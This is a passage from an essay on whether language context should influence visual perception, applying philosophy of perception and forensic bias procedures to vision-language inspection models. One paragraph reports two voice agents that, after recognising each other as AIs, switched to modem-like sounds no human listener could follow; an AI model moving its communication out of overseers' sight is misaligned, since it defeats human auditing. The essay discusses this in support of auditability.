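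He describes two mechanisms that could operate in such cases. In the first, the visual system compares shapes with a stored template of a snake, and the expectation loosens the standard for a match, so the hiker mistakes sticks and roots for snakes. In the second, the standard stays the same, but the visual system applies the template earlier and more often. The expectation affects which shapes the system examines but not whether they match, so the hiker finds more snakes without making more mistakes.

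Lyons uses these cases against Siegel's later work, which explains what is wrong with Jill's experience by comparing it to bad reasoning. In one comparison, an earlier belief leads to the same belief later, as when people cling to a view after losing their reasons for it. Lyons objects that this description also fits ordinary memory and the successful snake-spotter. Siegel accepts that some influence is beneficial. For example, a radiologist's training may make a tumour visible in an X-ray that looks unremarkable to anyone else. They agree about most of the examples but disagree about what separates beneficial influence from harmful influence.

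Lyons's criterion has a clear practical advantage for someone choosing between two designs, because an engineer can measure it. If a model makes fewer mistakes about photographs when it can read the work order, a reliabilist has no reason to withhold the work order. Siegel's concern about circular support is harder to turn into a test.

But a supervisor needs more than reliability, because a report can be more accurate on its own and still be less useful in combination with other evidence. Suppose the woods are full of snakes. Loosening the standard for a match may then make the hiker right more often, since most of the doubtful shapes will be snakes. By Lyons's criterion, the influence would be harmless or even good. Yet each sighting now partly reflects the hiker's expectation, so a companion who adds the sighting to that expectation, as if the two were separate evidence, will be too confident.

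The stricter mechanism largely avoids this problem, and it has a counterpart in the factory. Asking the model to check the slot for a clip directs its attention without telling it the answer, whereas telling it that the clip is in place may loosen its standard for seeing one. This is a reason for selective insulation, which gives the model the question but not the claim.

### What a supervisor would gain

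Fodor, Pylyshyn, Siegel and Lyons were writing about human perception, so applying their arguments to supervised AI is an inference from their work. The inference requires only that a model produce a visual report that someone else uses as evidence. If the system is insulated, this report depends on the image V and a fixed question q:

R = g(V, q)

Without insulation, it also depends on the language context C:

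R = g(V, q, C)

The extra term makes testing much harder. Suppose a factory has 1,000 test photographs of housings, some with missing clips. If perception is insulated, the factory can run the model once on each photograph and measure how often it overlooks a missing clip. That error rate applies to every later conversation, as long as the new photographs resemble the test set and the model and question stay the same. If the context can affect the report, the factory has to test combinations of photographs and texts. Even 200 sample work orders would make 200,000 combinations, and a technician could still write something unlike any of them. An average over the combinations could also be misleading, since a model might do very well with true work orders and very badly with false ones.

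Insulation also makes a report easier to reproduce. An investigator who wants to know why a faulty gearbox left the factory a year ago needs the photograph, the question and the same version of the model, but not the conversation, which the factory may have deleted or recorded only in part. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the investigator also needs the original random seed, or must run the model several times to see how much its reports vary.

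Two users who submit the same photograph should get the same report, apart from random variation. This is close to what Fodor wanted from theory-neutral observation. If a technician and a customer disagree about whether a clip was missing, they can both consult a description that neither has influenced. If the system's final answers to them differ, the difference must come from the texts they supplied or from how the system weighed those texts.

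An insulated report will still contain errors, including any that arise because the model learned in training to expect clips. But this expectation will be the same whatever the work order contains, so a tester can estimate its effect and allow for it. Researchers would need to measure how much accuracy and auditability real systems gain from insulation, since this cannot be worked out from the philosophical argument.

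### Counting the same note twice

A supervisor can also combine an insulated report with other evidence without counting anything twice. Suppose a supervisor at a chemical plant has to decide whether a valve is closed, and has a photograph of the valve and a note from an operator who thinks it is open. Before looking at either, the supervisor puts the odds of closed to open at 1:1.

The photograph favours "closed" by 4:1, which means that a photograph like this is four times as likely if the valve is closed as if it is open. The note favours "open" by 3:1, which is the same as 1:3 for "closed". If the operator did not rely on the photograph, and the two sources do not share some other cause of error, the supervisor can multiply the odds:

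1/1 × 4/1 × 1/3 = 4/3

The evidence slightly favours the valve being closed, with odds of 4:3, or a probability of 4/7 (about 57 per cent).

Now suppose that the model read the note before it described the photograph, and that the note has already shifted its report from 4:1 to 4:3. The supervisor assumes that the report reflects only the photograph and therefore counts the note again:

4/3 × 1/3 = 4/9

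The odds are now 4:9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31 per cent. The supervisor concludes that the valve is probably open, although the photograph and the note together suggest that it is probably closed. The supervisor's arithmetic is correct, but the supervisor treated the report as separate evidence from the note when the report already contained it, as Jill does with Jack's face.

The note doesn't have to affect the report fully for this to happen. Let k be the share of the note's weight that has already entered the report, where 0 means none of it and 1 means all of it. The supervisor's final odds are then

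4 × (1/3)^(1 + k)

When k is greater than about 0.26, these odds fall below even. If a quarter of the note's weight has leaked into the report, the supervisor is almost exactly undecided. If half has leaked, the probability that the valve is closed is about 43 per cent.

Double-counting is harder to notice when the note and the photograph agree. If the note had favoured "closed" by 3:1, the correct odds would have been 12:1, or 92 per cent. Counting the note twice gives 36:1, or 97 per cent. The conclusion is the same, but the supervisor thinks the risk of error is about one in 37 when it is really one in 13. A plant that requires a second inspection whenever the risk is above one in 20 would wrongly skip the inspection.

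The problem in this example goes away if the supervisor knows how far the note shifted the report and can undo the shift. The supervisor divides the reported odds of 4/3 by the note's 1/3 to recover the photograph's 4/1, then counts the note once. If the supervisor knows that the model gave the note exactly its proper weight, the reported odds are already the right final answer, and the supervisor doesn't need to count the note again. A system that reads everything together therefore misleads people who don't know what its report already includes, but it need not mislead others.

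In practice, a supervisor will seldom know the size of the shift, which may vary with the wording of the note, the clarity of the photograph, and where the note appears in the conversation. Many systems also answer in words, without giving odds that the supervisor could correct. And some shifts are impossible to undo. If the note leads the model to report "open" for both closed and open valves, the supervisor cannot tell from the report which kind was in the photograph, just as Jill sees an angry face whatever Jack's expression.

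Even if the model is insulated, the supervisor can still count the same evidence twice. The operator may have written the note after looking at the same photograph, so any defects in the photograph could affect both the note and the model's report. Or the operator may have copied one of the model's earlier reports into the plant's log, where the supervisor could mistake it for a separate source. That would be a gossip circle of the kind Siegel describes, and the supervisor would need a record of where the note came from to detect it.

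## The case for letting language guide perception

Insulation keeps a visual report separate from other evidence, but the report still has to be right, and a photograph alone often doesn't settle what is in it. Many different scenes can produce the same image. Vance and Stokes, in *Noise, uncertainty, and interest*, discuss a picture of a face in shadow, where a boundary line could be the edge of the jaw or only the edge of the shadow. Bayes' theorem gives the odds between the two:

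P(jaw | line) / P(shadow | line) = [P(line | jaw) / P(line | shadow)] × [P(jaw) / P(shadow)]

The first ratio on the right compares how well each possibility explains the line. If they explain it equally well, this ratio is 1 and the odds depend entirely on what the viewer thought likely beforehand, so a visual system with no prior knowledge could not choose between them.

Fodor agreed that vision needs background assumptions. The dispute is about whether those assumptions can include something the perceiver has only just learned. Suppose an inspection model was trained mostly on images of silver clips, and a photograph shows a dark patch in the slot. Given that training, the patch is probably an empty hole. But if the work order says this batch has black clips, the patch may well be a clip. An insulated model can't use the work order to interpret the photograph, so it relies on a general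 expectation that is wrong for this batch.

### Churchland's reply to Fodor

Churchland's first objection was that encapsulation doesn't make observation neutral. If everyone's vision relies on the same built-in assumptions and nobody can revise them, people will agree about what they see, but the assumptions may still be false. Churchland called this "universal dogmatism". Copies of one insulated model could likewise all agree and all be wrong.

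He illustrated the point with an imaginary community whose members believe that heat is a fluid, caloric, which objects hold under pressure. When they touch a hot kettle, they think they feel its high caloric pressure. One of their philosophers notices that lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in cold water and cold to a hand that has been in hot water, even when the person knows why. The philosopher concludes that perceiving caloric pressure doesn't depend on anyone's theories. This argument has the same form as Fodor's argument from the Müller-Lyer figure, and it must be mistaken, because caloric doesn't exist.

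Churchland also thought that perception was much less closed than Fodor supposed. People quickly learn to flip ambiguous figures, such as the duck-rabbit, at will. If a folded card of a single colour stands so that one inner face is slightly shaded, a viewer can close one eye and imagine that the fold is nearer than the outer edges. The two faces then appear to be different colours, because the shading no longer makes sense as a shadow.

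Fodor replied in the same issue of the journal with *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"* (1988). According to Stokes and Bergeron, in *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*, he responded in part that some apparent effects of belief on perception are really effects of shifting attention. Someone who switches between seeing a duck and seeing a rabbit in the duck-rabbit figure may simply be attending to a different part of it.

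That response works less well for Churchland's example of people who wore lenses that turned the visual world upside down. Knowing what the lenses did didn't help them, but after about a week of ordinary activity the world reportedly stopped looking inverted. When they took the lenses off, they were briefly disoriented again. According to Stokes and Bergeron, Fodor answered that the visual system had adjusted itself without using any beliefs.

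Churchland had expected an objection of this kind and thought it missed the point. He wrote that nobody had claimed a new belief immediately changes what a scientist sees. Most first-year physics students memorise Newton's laws and go on seeing moving objects as before. The few whose perception changes have spent a long time applying the laws. Musicians likewise learn to hear the structure of a chord through both theory and practice.

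This defence makes Churchland's position more plausible but less useful to someone who wants to show a model the work order. His best cases involve influence during development. The equivalent for a model is training, which insulation doesn't limit. Those cases are a good reason to retrain a visual system whose assumptions turn out to be wrong. Churchland also pointed out that more nerve fibres run from the visual cortex back to an early relay station than run forwards from it, which suggests that higher areas control lower ones. But Stokes and Bergeron, who believe in cognitive penetration themselves, decline to rely on such anatomical evidence, because neuroscientists have no agreed way to tell which brain structures hold a person's beliefs.

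One of Churchland's arguments does apply to insulated systems. He noted that even if everyone had the same sensations, people with different concepts would make different judgements about them. A report in words also depends on concepts, so even an insulated inspection model must have learned what a retaining clip is before it can report on one.

### Thinking as a way to see better

Defenders of modularity usually treat it as the default view. When a critic produces an experiment in which belief seems to alter, or "penetrate", perception, a defender explains the result as an effect of attention or judgement. Stokes, in a summary of his book, argues that modularity doesn't deserve this advantage, because neither the classic arguments for it nor its power to explain the evidence is strong enough. In a comment on the summary, Sam Clarke asked whether modularity wouldn't gain strong support if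 penetration never occurred. Stokes objects that treating modularity as the default makes a study interesting only if it refutes modularity, so philosophers overlook other ways thought could help perception.

Stokes's own examples are experts such as radiologists, birdwatchers and fingerprint examiners. They recognise things in their field quickly and often automatically, their eyes move differently from a novice's, and they hold more in visual short-term memory. Stokes thinks the best explanation is that experts have different perceptual experiences, and don't merely draw better conclusions from the same ones. He also thinks these differences depend on what the experts have learned intellectually. Exposure to the images often doesn't produce the skill unless people also learn the relevant categories, and the skill usually doesn't carry over to equally complex tasks in other fields.

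If Stokes is right, thinking can improve perception. He gives the radiologist credit for seeing well, because the improvement came from deliberate study. Most of the literature on cognitive penetration concerns errors, such as a face that wrongly looks angry, which can make any influence of thought on perception seem like contamination. Stokes accepts that this influence has risks, and mentions people's difficulty in recognising faces of other races.

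Another commenter suggested that the visual system might learn the categories by itself, or that an interest in birds might lead someone both to read about them and, separately, to get better at spotting them. Stokes replied that his claim doesn't depend on a particular mechanism. Some experts may have different experiences because belief penetrates their vision, and others because they have learned where to direct their attention. That flexibility makes his view easier to defend but harder to turn into advice for a designer. A radiologist's training takes years, and the closest equivalent is again a well-trained encoder. To justify giving a model text along with each image, one needs a theory of how words affect perception at the time of looking.

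### Labels that feed back into vision

Lupyan (2012), in *Linguistically Modulated Perception and Cognition*, proposes the label-feedback hypothesis. On this account, when someone sees a chair, its name becomes active in their mind and strengthens the visual features that best distinguish chairs from other things. Their representation of the chair temporarily moves closer to those of other chairs and further from those of tables. Hearing the word "chair" strengthens the effect, and keeping the mind busy with other words weakens it. Lupyan wanted to explain why some effects of vocabulary on colour judgements disappear under that kind of distraction, which would be odd if language had permanently reshaped people's vision.

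He demonstrated the mechanism in a small neural network with two-way connections between visual features and names. He trained it on two categories, which we can call chairs and tables, each made up of variations on a prototype. The network learned to name an object from its features and to produce typical features from a name. Because each name covered many objects, "chair" became linked to features that most chairs share, such as having a back, and not to features that vary, such as being brown.

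Lupyan then compared the network's representations in three conditions. When he cut the feedback from names, the two categories differed only as much as their visual features did. When the network produced a name itself and the name fed back, the categories moved apart. They separated most clearly when he supplied the correct name along with the object. A label can therefore make an object easier to classify even if it adds no new fact about that object.

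But as the network's representation of a chair becomes more typical, it records that chair's peculiarities less accurately. Lupyan found that a label has the most effect on objects that are already typical, because the network fills in unknown features with the usual values for the category. This is worrying for an inspection system. A gearbox housing with one clip missing is otherwise typical, so if the slot is hard to see, the label "gearbox housing" would tend to make the system represent a clip that isn't there, even though the label is correct. Feedback of this kind is well suited to classifying an object but poorly suited to finding the one way it differs from others of its kind.

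### Expectation weighted by reliability

Predictive processing is a more general theory, which holds that expectation is part of how all perception works. Its best-known philosophical advocates are Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy. As Vance and Stokes explain it, the brain has a hierarchy of levels, each predicting the activity of the one below. When a prediction is wrong, the difference between it and the input passes upwards as an error signal, and the higher levels revise their hypotheses.

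Hohwy infers that we should expect beliefs to affect perception, since no theoretical or anatomical border keeps high-level predictions from reaching low levels. Cermeño-Aínsa (2021), in *Predictive coding and the strong thesis of cognitive penetrability*, concludes that the influence should reach every level of perceptual processing. Vance and Stokes notice that Hohwy's argument is missing a step, because a high level could in principle predict a lower one without changing it, just as predicting rain doesn't make it rain. They supply the step by pointing to some neural networks in which a higher layer makes its prediction by activating the layer below.

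A prediction error can mean that the expectation was wrong or that the input was noisy. *Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception* describes the theory's solution, which is that the brain gives each source an influence that depends on its estimated reliability. In the simplest case, with two independent estimates of one quantity, the best combination is

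estimate = (w₁ × image + w₂ × expectation) / (w₁ + w₂)

where each weight w is 1 divided by the variance of that source, so that a source with larger errors counts for less.

Suppose a photograph of a pressure gauge seems to read 80, while the operator's log leads the viewer to expect 60, with a standard deviation of 5. If the photograph is sharp, with a standard deviation of 2, the inverse-variance weights are 0.25 for the photograph and 0.04 for the log, and the combined estimate is 77.2. If the photograph is blurred, with a standard deviation of 10, its weight falls to 0.01 and the estimate drops to 64. That estimate has a standard deviation of about 4.5, lower than that of either the blurred photograph or the log alone. Even a poor expectation improves the estimate if it is weighted correctly. *Expectation generation and its effect on subsequent pain and visual perception* states that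 drawing perception towards what the perceiver expects helps when the contextual information is relevant.

This arithmetic doesn't require the log to influence the reading of the gauge, since a supervisor could write down 80 and 60 separately and combine them later. Predictive processing gives a reason to combine the two sources earlier. For example, the visual system may at first be undecided about whether the line is a jaw or a shadow. If it keeps both possibilities open until higher levels recognise a face, they can help it settle on a jaw, but Vance and Stokes suggest that the recognition may come too late if it has already settled on a shadow. A visual system that has to finish interpreting an image without context may discard detail that the context would have explained.

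The theory can also explain why the Müller-Lyer illusion persists. Hohwy proposes that beliefs have little effect when low levels have already accounted for the input, because hardly any error is left for higher levels to deal with. If so, beliefs should matter most when the input is noisy or ambiguous. A false work order would then do the most damage on dark and blurred photographs, where a human would also find it hardest to catch the mistake.

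Vance and Stokes doubt that clear images are so safe, because many of the best-known experiments that seem to show penetration used plainly visible objects. In one, people adjusted a picture of a banana until it looked grey. Researchers still dispute whether those experiments show penetration, so they are weak evidence against Hohwy, but they are a reason not to assume that a good camera solves the problem.

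The benefit in the gauge example came from weighting each source correctly, so showing that current models combine text and images isn't enough to apply the theory to them. The basic design of a transformer doesn't ensure that it weights a technician's note by how reliable such notes are, and whether it learns to do so in training is an empirical question.

### An encoder that reads the prompt

SteerViT, an early-fusion encoder, is the most direct demonstration of how language can help machine vision before any description is generated. Ruthardt and colleagues built it to correct a bias in encoders such as DINOv2, which mostly represent whatever is most prominent in an image. Given a photograph of a cat in a room with a bookshelf and a remote control, DINOv2 produces a representation mainly of the cat.

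They started with a frozen DINOv2 encoder of 12 layers. A separate frozen language model, RoBERTa, turns the prompt into vectors, and a small network maps these into the format of the image patches. In every second layer of the encoder they inserted cross-attention from the patches to the words:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) U

Z → Z + tanh(α) A

Here Z holds the patch vectors. The model computes the queries Q from the patches, and the keys K and values U from the words. It compares each patch's query with every word's key, the softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and the patch receives the weighted sum of the words' values. The number d, the length of a key, keeps the scores in a sensible range. This lookup runs in the opposite direction to Flamingo's.

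The factor tanh(α) is a gate, and each new layer learns its own α. The researchers set every α to zero at the start. Since tanh(0) = 0, the text initially had no effect and the model behaved exactly like the original encoder. Because tanh has a slope of 1 at zero, small changes in α still changed the output, so training could gradually increase the text's influence. A version trained without the gate was 4.2 points less accurate on detailed classification.

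To make the encoder use the text, they trained it to find the part of an image that a phrase describes. For each patch i, a simple classifier outputs a probability pᵢ, and the training minimises

L = −Σᵢ yᵢ log pᵢ

where yᵢ is the fraction of the patch that the described object covers. The model can do well only if information from the words reaches the right patches. Training used 162,000 images and 2.28 million pairs of images and phrases, but adjusted only about 21 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has.

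The main test was to retrieve images by a minor object. The researchers took 100 photographs of each of six kinds of scene and used an image-editing model to add one of five objects to each, making five versions of every photograph. For example, given a kitchen with a fruit bowl, the encoder had to pick out another kitchen with a fruit bowl from 495 edited images of other kitchens. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. DINOv2 alone was right 43.7 per cent of the time, and SteerViT, given a short description of the object, was right 96.0 per cent of the time. On a harder benchmark of unedited photographs, adding the text raised the success rate from 9.6 to 25.4 per cent.

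In one comparison, the researchers added the prompt's vector to the finished image vectors of CLIP and SigLIP, and retrieval improved by only 0.02 per cent. This is weaker evidence against adding text after encoding than it seems, because they added the same vector to every image in a search, which would hardly change which images were most alike. When they trained a late-fusion version of DINOv2, with the text entering only after the last layer, it reached 93.3 per cent. The finished encoding evidently did contain information about the fruit bowl, which a trained component could extract.

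Early fusion had a clearer advantage with MAE, a weaker encoder, reaching 74.9 per cent on the same retrieval task against 41.0 for trained late fusion. Its advantage was also clearer when the model had to tell one particular mug or shoe from others of its kind, where it scored 58.1 against 36.6 with a detailed description. So the need for early fusion depends on how much the encoder preserves by itself and how fine the required detail is.

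The researchers also tested where the encoder attends by joining four photographs into a mosaic and comparing the attention map of the encoder's summary vector with the true outline of a named object. Their score, PR-AUC, is 100 per cent when the map ranks every patch of the object above every other patch. DINOv2 scored 14.3 per cent and SteerViT scored 50.2 per cent. The text made the encoder attend much more to the named object, though still far from perfectly.

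### What the prompt can cost

The encoder's dependence on text produces these gains but also makes it vulnerable to wrong text. When the researchers replaced the description with that of a randomly chosen wrong object, SteerViT's retrieval accuracy fell by 48.3 points to about 47.7 per cent, slightly above the 43.7 per cent that DINOv2 achieved without text. On average, then, a wrong prompt cancelled the benefit of prompting but did no further harm. In two of the six scenes, however, accuracy was lower than with no text, by about 10 points in bathrooms and 13 points in streets.

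This experiment measured whether the encoder overlooked an object that was there. It did not test whether the wrong prompt made the encoder represent the named object as present, which is the error a false work order could cause. The training objective gives some grounds for concern, because it can teach the encoder where a clip is but not that a clip is absent. If the described object is missing from the image, every yᵢ is zero, and L is zero whatever the model does.

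In a test on industrial defects, SteerViT was given prompts such as "the anomaly in the" followed by the product's name. It scored 82.1 for locating defects on one benchmark, close to the 84.5 of the best specialised method, although it had not been trained for the task. It did especially well on flaws in textured surfaces. But it could not reliably detect an upside-down metal nut, because the nut had no visible damage and the model had never learned what a correct one looked like. A missing clip is more like the upside-down nut than like a scratch, so the model might miss that too.

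Vague prompts also lowered performance slightly. When the task was to identify a particular mug or shoe, the score fell from 29.6 without text to 27.9 with a prompt that gave only the category. This fits Lupyan's theory, since the word "mug" draws attention to what mugs have in common. The score of 58.1 required a detailed description of the individual object, written by another model. That description gave the encoder information about the object's appearance as well as what to look for.

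SteerViT lets a user reduce the influence of text by multiplying every α by a number between 0 and 1, which weakens the gates. A factor of 0 restores the original encoder exactly. An inspector could run the same photograph with and without the prompt and see which patch vectors changed. In tests with DINOv2 and SigLIP, a factor of 0.6 gave the best balance between responding to text and preserving general visual quality.

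A defender of insulation can accept most of these results and reply that a question may direct the search without supplying the answer, as with Lyons's more successful hiker. The words "the fruit bowl with fresh red apples" specified what SteerViT should look for, but not which photographs contained it. A supervisor could likewise give the encoder the words "the retaining clip in the right-hand slot" without giving it the technician's claim.

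## The case for looking first and reading the context afterwards

An inspection model that never reads the work order cannot learn that this batch has black clips. A model that reads it before looking may repeat the technician's mistake. The intermediate position keeps the context but delays it. The model first describes the photograph without access to the language context and stores the description as a record. Then it reads the work order and gives a final answer. The record R is an insulated report of the kind described earlier, and the final answer A combines it with the language context C:

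A = h(R, C)

The work order can change A but not R, so a supervisor can compare the two. A designer can build this with two model calls. The first describes the image without seeing the text, and the second weighs that description against the text.

The arrangement only works if the record keeps enough detail. Suppose the photograph shows a dark patch in the slot and the witness writes "clip missing". The arbiter then reads in the work order that the clips are black, but it can't tell from those two words whether the patch was shaped like a clip or like a hole. If the witness had written "dark patch, with a straight raised edge along one side", the arbiter could have concluded that the patch was a clip. The record should describe shapes, colours and positions before it names any parts, and it should mention other possible readings where the image is unclear.

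### Early vision and late vision

Raftopoulos (2017), in *Pre-cueing, the Epistemic Role of Early Vision*, holds that early vision is closed to thought because its processes never draw on beliefs as a source of information. This is close to Pylyshyn's view, but Raftopoulos also describes a later visual stage that is open to thought. Lyons (2020) describes the two stages in *The cognitive impenetrability of early vision*. Early vision delivers what Lyons calls structural information, such as the colour, texture, motion and three-dimensional shape of objects as seen from the viewer's position. Late vision identifies the objects, and the viewer's knowledge can affect it.

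According to *Cognitive Penetration and Attention* (Gross, 2017), Raftopoulos holds that early vision ends about 120 milliseconds after an image appears. By then, signals have passed forward through the visual areas and set up some local feedback. Feedback from higher areas arrives later and may reuse the same areas, so the two stages happen at different times but not necessarily in different places. If this is right, people have a description of a scene before their beliefs can affect it, much as a look-first system would.

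Lyons complains that Raftopoulos never settles what makes vision early. Raftopoulos sometimes defines it by content (structural or categorical), sometimes by format (picture-like or symbolic), and sometimes by timing, with a cutoff somewhere between 150 and 170 milliseconds. These three tests need not give the same boundary. Raftopoulos's early vision even represents what a surface lets the viewer do, and Lyons can't see how a picture-like format could represent something as climbable. He prefers Raftopoulos's older approach, which defined early vision as whatever stage thought cannot influence and then looked for evidence of what that stage contains. Lyons accepts one such stipulation without argument, but expects an argument for every further claim.

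A designer can take the same approach. The first stage of a look-first system ends where the designer introduces the language context, so nobody has to discover the boundary. The designer still has to show by testing that the record made before that point contains what a supervisor needs.

Lyons and Raftopoulos also disagree about pre-cueing, in which people know what to look for before the image appears. Hearing a word, for example, may let people see degraded letters of that word that they would otherwise miss. Raftopoulos accepts that such cues affect early vision but denies that this is cognitive penetration, because the adjustment happens before visual processing starts. Lyons finds this ad hoc. He sees no reason to think that biasing a visual detector in advance harms a person's evidence more or less than biasing it halfway through.

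Raftopoulos replies that the effects of a cue are easy to reverse, since one can tell the viewer to attend to something else. Lyons grants this for attention to a place, but doubts that someone with an overwhelming fear of ducks could see the rabbit in the duck-rabbit figure on request. Gross also sees a tension between Raftopoulos's claim that these cues speed up early vision without changing its content and his suggestion that they can affect how people interpret ambiguous figures.

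Lyons's side of this dispute matters more for machines. A technician's claim that reaches the model two messages before the photograph acts like a cue, and it can bias the model's report as much as a claim that arrives with the photograph. A look-first system has to withhold both kinds of claim until the model has reported what it sees.

### Whether a question may guide the look

The perception model still needs some instruction about what to describe, since a full description of a gearbox housing could run to many pages. The strongest philosophical reason to allow this instruction comes from Quilty-Dunn, who argues in *Attention and Encapsulation* that attention never breaches encapsulation, even when it acts in the middle of visual processing.

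Attention strengthens some signals and weakens others, but it doesn't add beliefs to an encapsulated process's database. The database for working out shape from shading, for instance, includes the assumption that light comes from above and slightly to the left. Quilty-Dunn's example is a picture that looks like random dots until someone mentions a Dalmatian. The viewer's knowledge of Dalmatians may direct attention to certain places and features, and the viewer then sees the dog. The process that computes shape still hasn't used that knowledge. Another process used it to strengthen or weaken the signals that the shape process receives.

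Attention of this kind cannot make people see whatever they associate with a picture. People associate Dalmatians with firehouses, but no amount of attention will make them see a firehouse among the dots. Quilty-Dunn accepts that attention can still do harm. A frightened person's attention may boost the snake-like features of an ambiguous shape, so that the person sees a snake and treats the sight as a reason for the fear. He concludes that philosophers should separate the debate about how the mind is built from the debate about whether a percept is good evidence.

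Clarke (2020), in *Cognitive penetration and informational encapsulation*, draws a similar distinction in a different way. Vision may consist of many modules, each passing its output to the next. Thought could alter a representation as it passes between two modules, and the second module would then process the altered input using only its own database. Beliefs would have penetrated vision, although every module in it remained encapsulated.

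Clarke supports this with a 2002 experiment by Brockmole and colleagues. Participants saw 12 dots in a five-by-five grid, then 12 more, and had to find the one position left empty. They did well if the second set followed within about 50 milliseconds, because vision merged the two. At 100 milliseconds they did badly, since they could remember only about four dots from the first set. When the researchers told participants to imagine the first dots were still there, and waited 1.5 to 5 seconds before showing the second set, participants did almost as well as if all 24 dots had appeared together. Clarke suggests that the imagined dots joined the seen ones in a store at the joint between middle and high levels of vision. He takes the fact that they entered only there as a sign that the modules on either side are closed. He admits that penetration at the joints still raises Siegel's worry about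 circular support.

In many vision-language models, earlier text can start to alter the image tokens once they enter the language model. A developer who says only that the encoder receives no text has described the architecture but hasn't established whether text influenced the visual evidence.

Engineers use the word "attention" differently from Quilty-Dunn. An image token that attends to a word takes in information from that word, which counts as access by Quilty-Dunn's test. Cropping the photograph around the right-hand slot is attention in his sense, because the question determines which pixels the model processes but no words enter the processing.

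A question may therefore guide where the model looks without breaching encapsulation, but not every question is safe. A work order can still send the model to the wrong flange. The factory can prevent this by fixing the list of places to inspect before any work order arrives and using the same list for every housing.

The wording of the question matters too. In *Biased and Biasing*, the psychologist Dror (2025) recommends asking witnesses who view video footage of a crime whether they can identify anyone, because naming a suspect starts them looking for that suspect. "What is in the right-hand slot?" is a safer question than "Is the retaining clip in the right-hand slot?", though it may produce a vaguer answer. A system can ask the open question first, store the reply, and then ask the narrower one.

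### Language at the boundary of a model

Xie and Alanwar argue that a model should use language for input and output but not for its internal representations. They compare a word to an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share. The word "car" takes a few bytes, while a photograph takes a few hundred thousand. The word can be this short because the listener supplies the picture, which never quite matches the speaker's.

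Xie and Alanwar argue partly from how slowly people put out information. Speech carries about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, and people's total behavioural output is about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in about a billion bits per second. Language, they argue, suits the slow, step-by-step part of human thought, and machines don't have to work that slowly. They also point out that people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do algebra and reason about other people's minds.

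This thesis concerns the format of a model's representations, while encapsulation concerns what information can reach them. Even if a model represented gearboxes in a code unlike any human language, a false work order could change that representation. The two proposals fit together well, though, because a witness could process the image in whatever form suits images and use words only to write the record.

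Xie and Alanwar admit that moving language to a model's boundary makes the model harder to audit. They begin with a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents speaking English each confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched to modem-like sounds that no listener could follow. Auditors can most easily read what a model can put into words, so choosing its internal format means trading capacity against oversight. They add that even people's verbal reports aren't a faithful audit, because people often explain their choices with reasons that did not cause them.

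A written record has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it leaves out whatever the model has no words for. Xie and Alanwar cite the finding that describing a face in words makes it harder to recognise afterwards. Other researchers have replicated this effect, though its size depends on when people give the description. The system should therefore keep the photograph with the record and let the arbiter ask for a second look. The second description will not be independent of the work order, so the system should store it alongside the first.

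### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have developed the most detailed human procedure for looking at evidence before reading its context. The case of Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer in Oregon, shows that they had good reason to. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) recounts how senior FBI examiners declared themselves "100%" certain that a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombing was his, when it was someone else's.

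A database search had picked out Mayfield's print as similar. The examiners compared the two prints side by side without first analysing each one alone, and they knew Mayfield was on an FBI watch list. The colleagues who verified the match knew the first examiner's conclusion, so their agreement was not independent. An official review found that confirmation bias had contributed to the error.

In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) describe a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, which refines a method that several of its proponents had published in 2008. It has four steps:

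1. The examiner studies the trace from the crime scene alone and documents its features.
2. The examiner notes a level of confidence for these judgements, for example with a score or a colour code.
3. The examiner sees the suspect's sample for the first time and compares it with the trace.
4. The examiner may revise the original analysis, but only within set limits, and documents every change.

The procedure is for information that is relevant but potentially biasing, such as the suspect's fingerprint, which an examiner must eventually see to make a comparison. The examiner never needs to see the suspect's criminal record, so a case manager can withhold it.

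The limits in the fourth step are the main addition to the 2008 version, which let examiners change anything as long as they documented it. Dror and colleagues object that documenting a change makes bias easier to notice but does nothing to prevent it. Forbidding all changes would be too strict, because the suspect's sample can alert an examiner to a real oversight. As a compromise, they suggest that a laboratory could cap the proportion of features an examiner may change, let examiners add features but not delete them, or tie revisions to confidence. Under the last option, examiners could revise a tentative judgement fairly freely, but the laboratory would either forbid changes to a confident one or require a blind review by a colleague.

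The confidence levels are useful even before the comparison. If an examiner marks many features as doubtful, the laboratory can have several people analyse the trace independently and reach a consensus before any of them sees the suspect's sample. Dror and colleagues also cite an FBI study in which an examiner who made an erroneous identification had substantially revised the first analysis after seeing the comparison print.

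The confidence rule would be easy to apply to an inspection model. If the witness is unsure whether the slot is empty, the arbiter can rely on the work order. If the witness is confident that the slot is empty but the final answer is that the clip is in place, the system can send the housing to a person. The rule depends on confidence scores that track accuracy, and the factory would have to check this on photographs with known answers.

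In 2021, Dror and Kukucka expanded the method to cover forensic work that doesn't involve comparing two samples, such as autopsies and digital forensics. The expanded version ranks each piece of information by how strongly it pushes towards a conclusion, how objective it is, and how relevant it is to the task. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts then begin with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

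Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned this into a worksheet for rating information from 1 to 5 on biasing power and irrelevance. A suspect's confession gets a 5 on both, so an examiner shouldn't see it. The crime-scene sample itself usually gets a 1 on both. Some ratings depend on the examiner's job. For example, the type of crime is highly relevant to a bloodstain pattern analyst but barely relevant to a fingerprint examiner.

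### What context did to fingerprint and DNA experts

The best-known experiment behind these procedures is reported in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, by Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006). Five fingerprint experts from different countries had agreed to be tested but did not know when or whether the test would happen, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*. Each then received a pair of prints from one of their own old cases, which they had declared a match about five years earlier. This time the researchers told them that the prints were those that led to the wrongful arrest in the Madrid case. The experts could use their normal laboratory equipment. According to The Psychologist, one expert still found a match, three found that the prints did not match, and one could not decide.

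Five people is a very small sample, and no comparison group re-examined old prints without the misleading story. Some changes of mind would have happened anyway. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10 per cent of the time. If each of the five experts had an independent 10 per cent chance of changing, the probability of at least four changes would be

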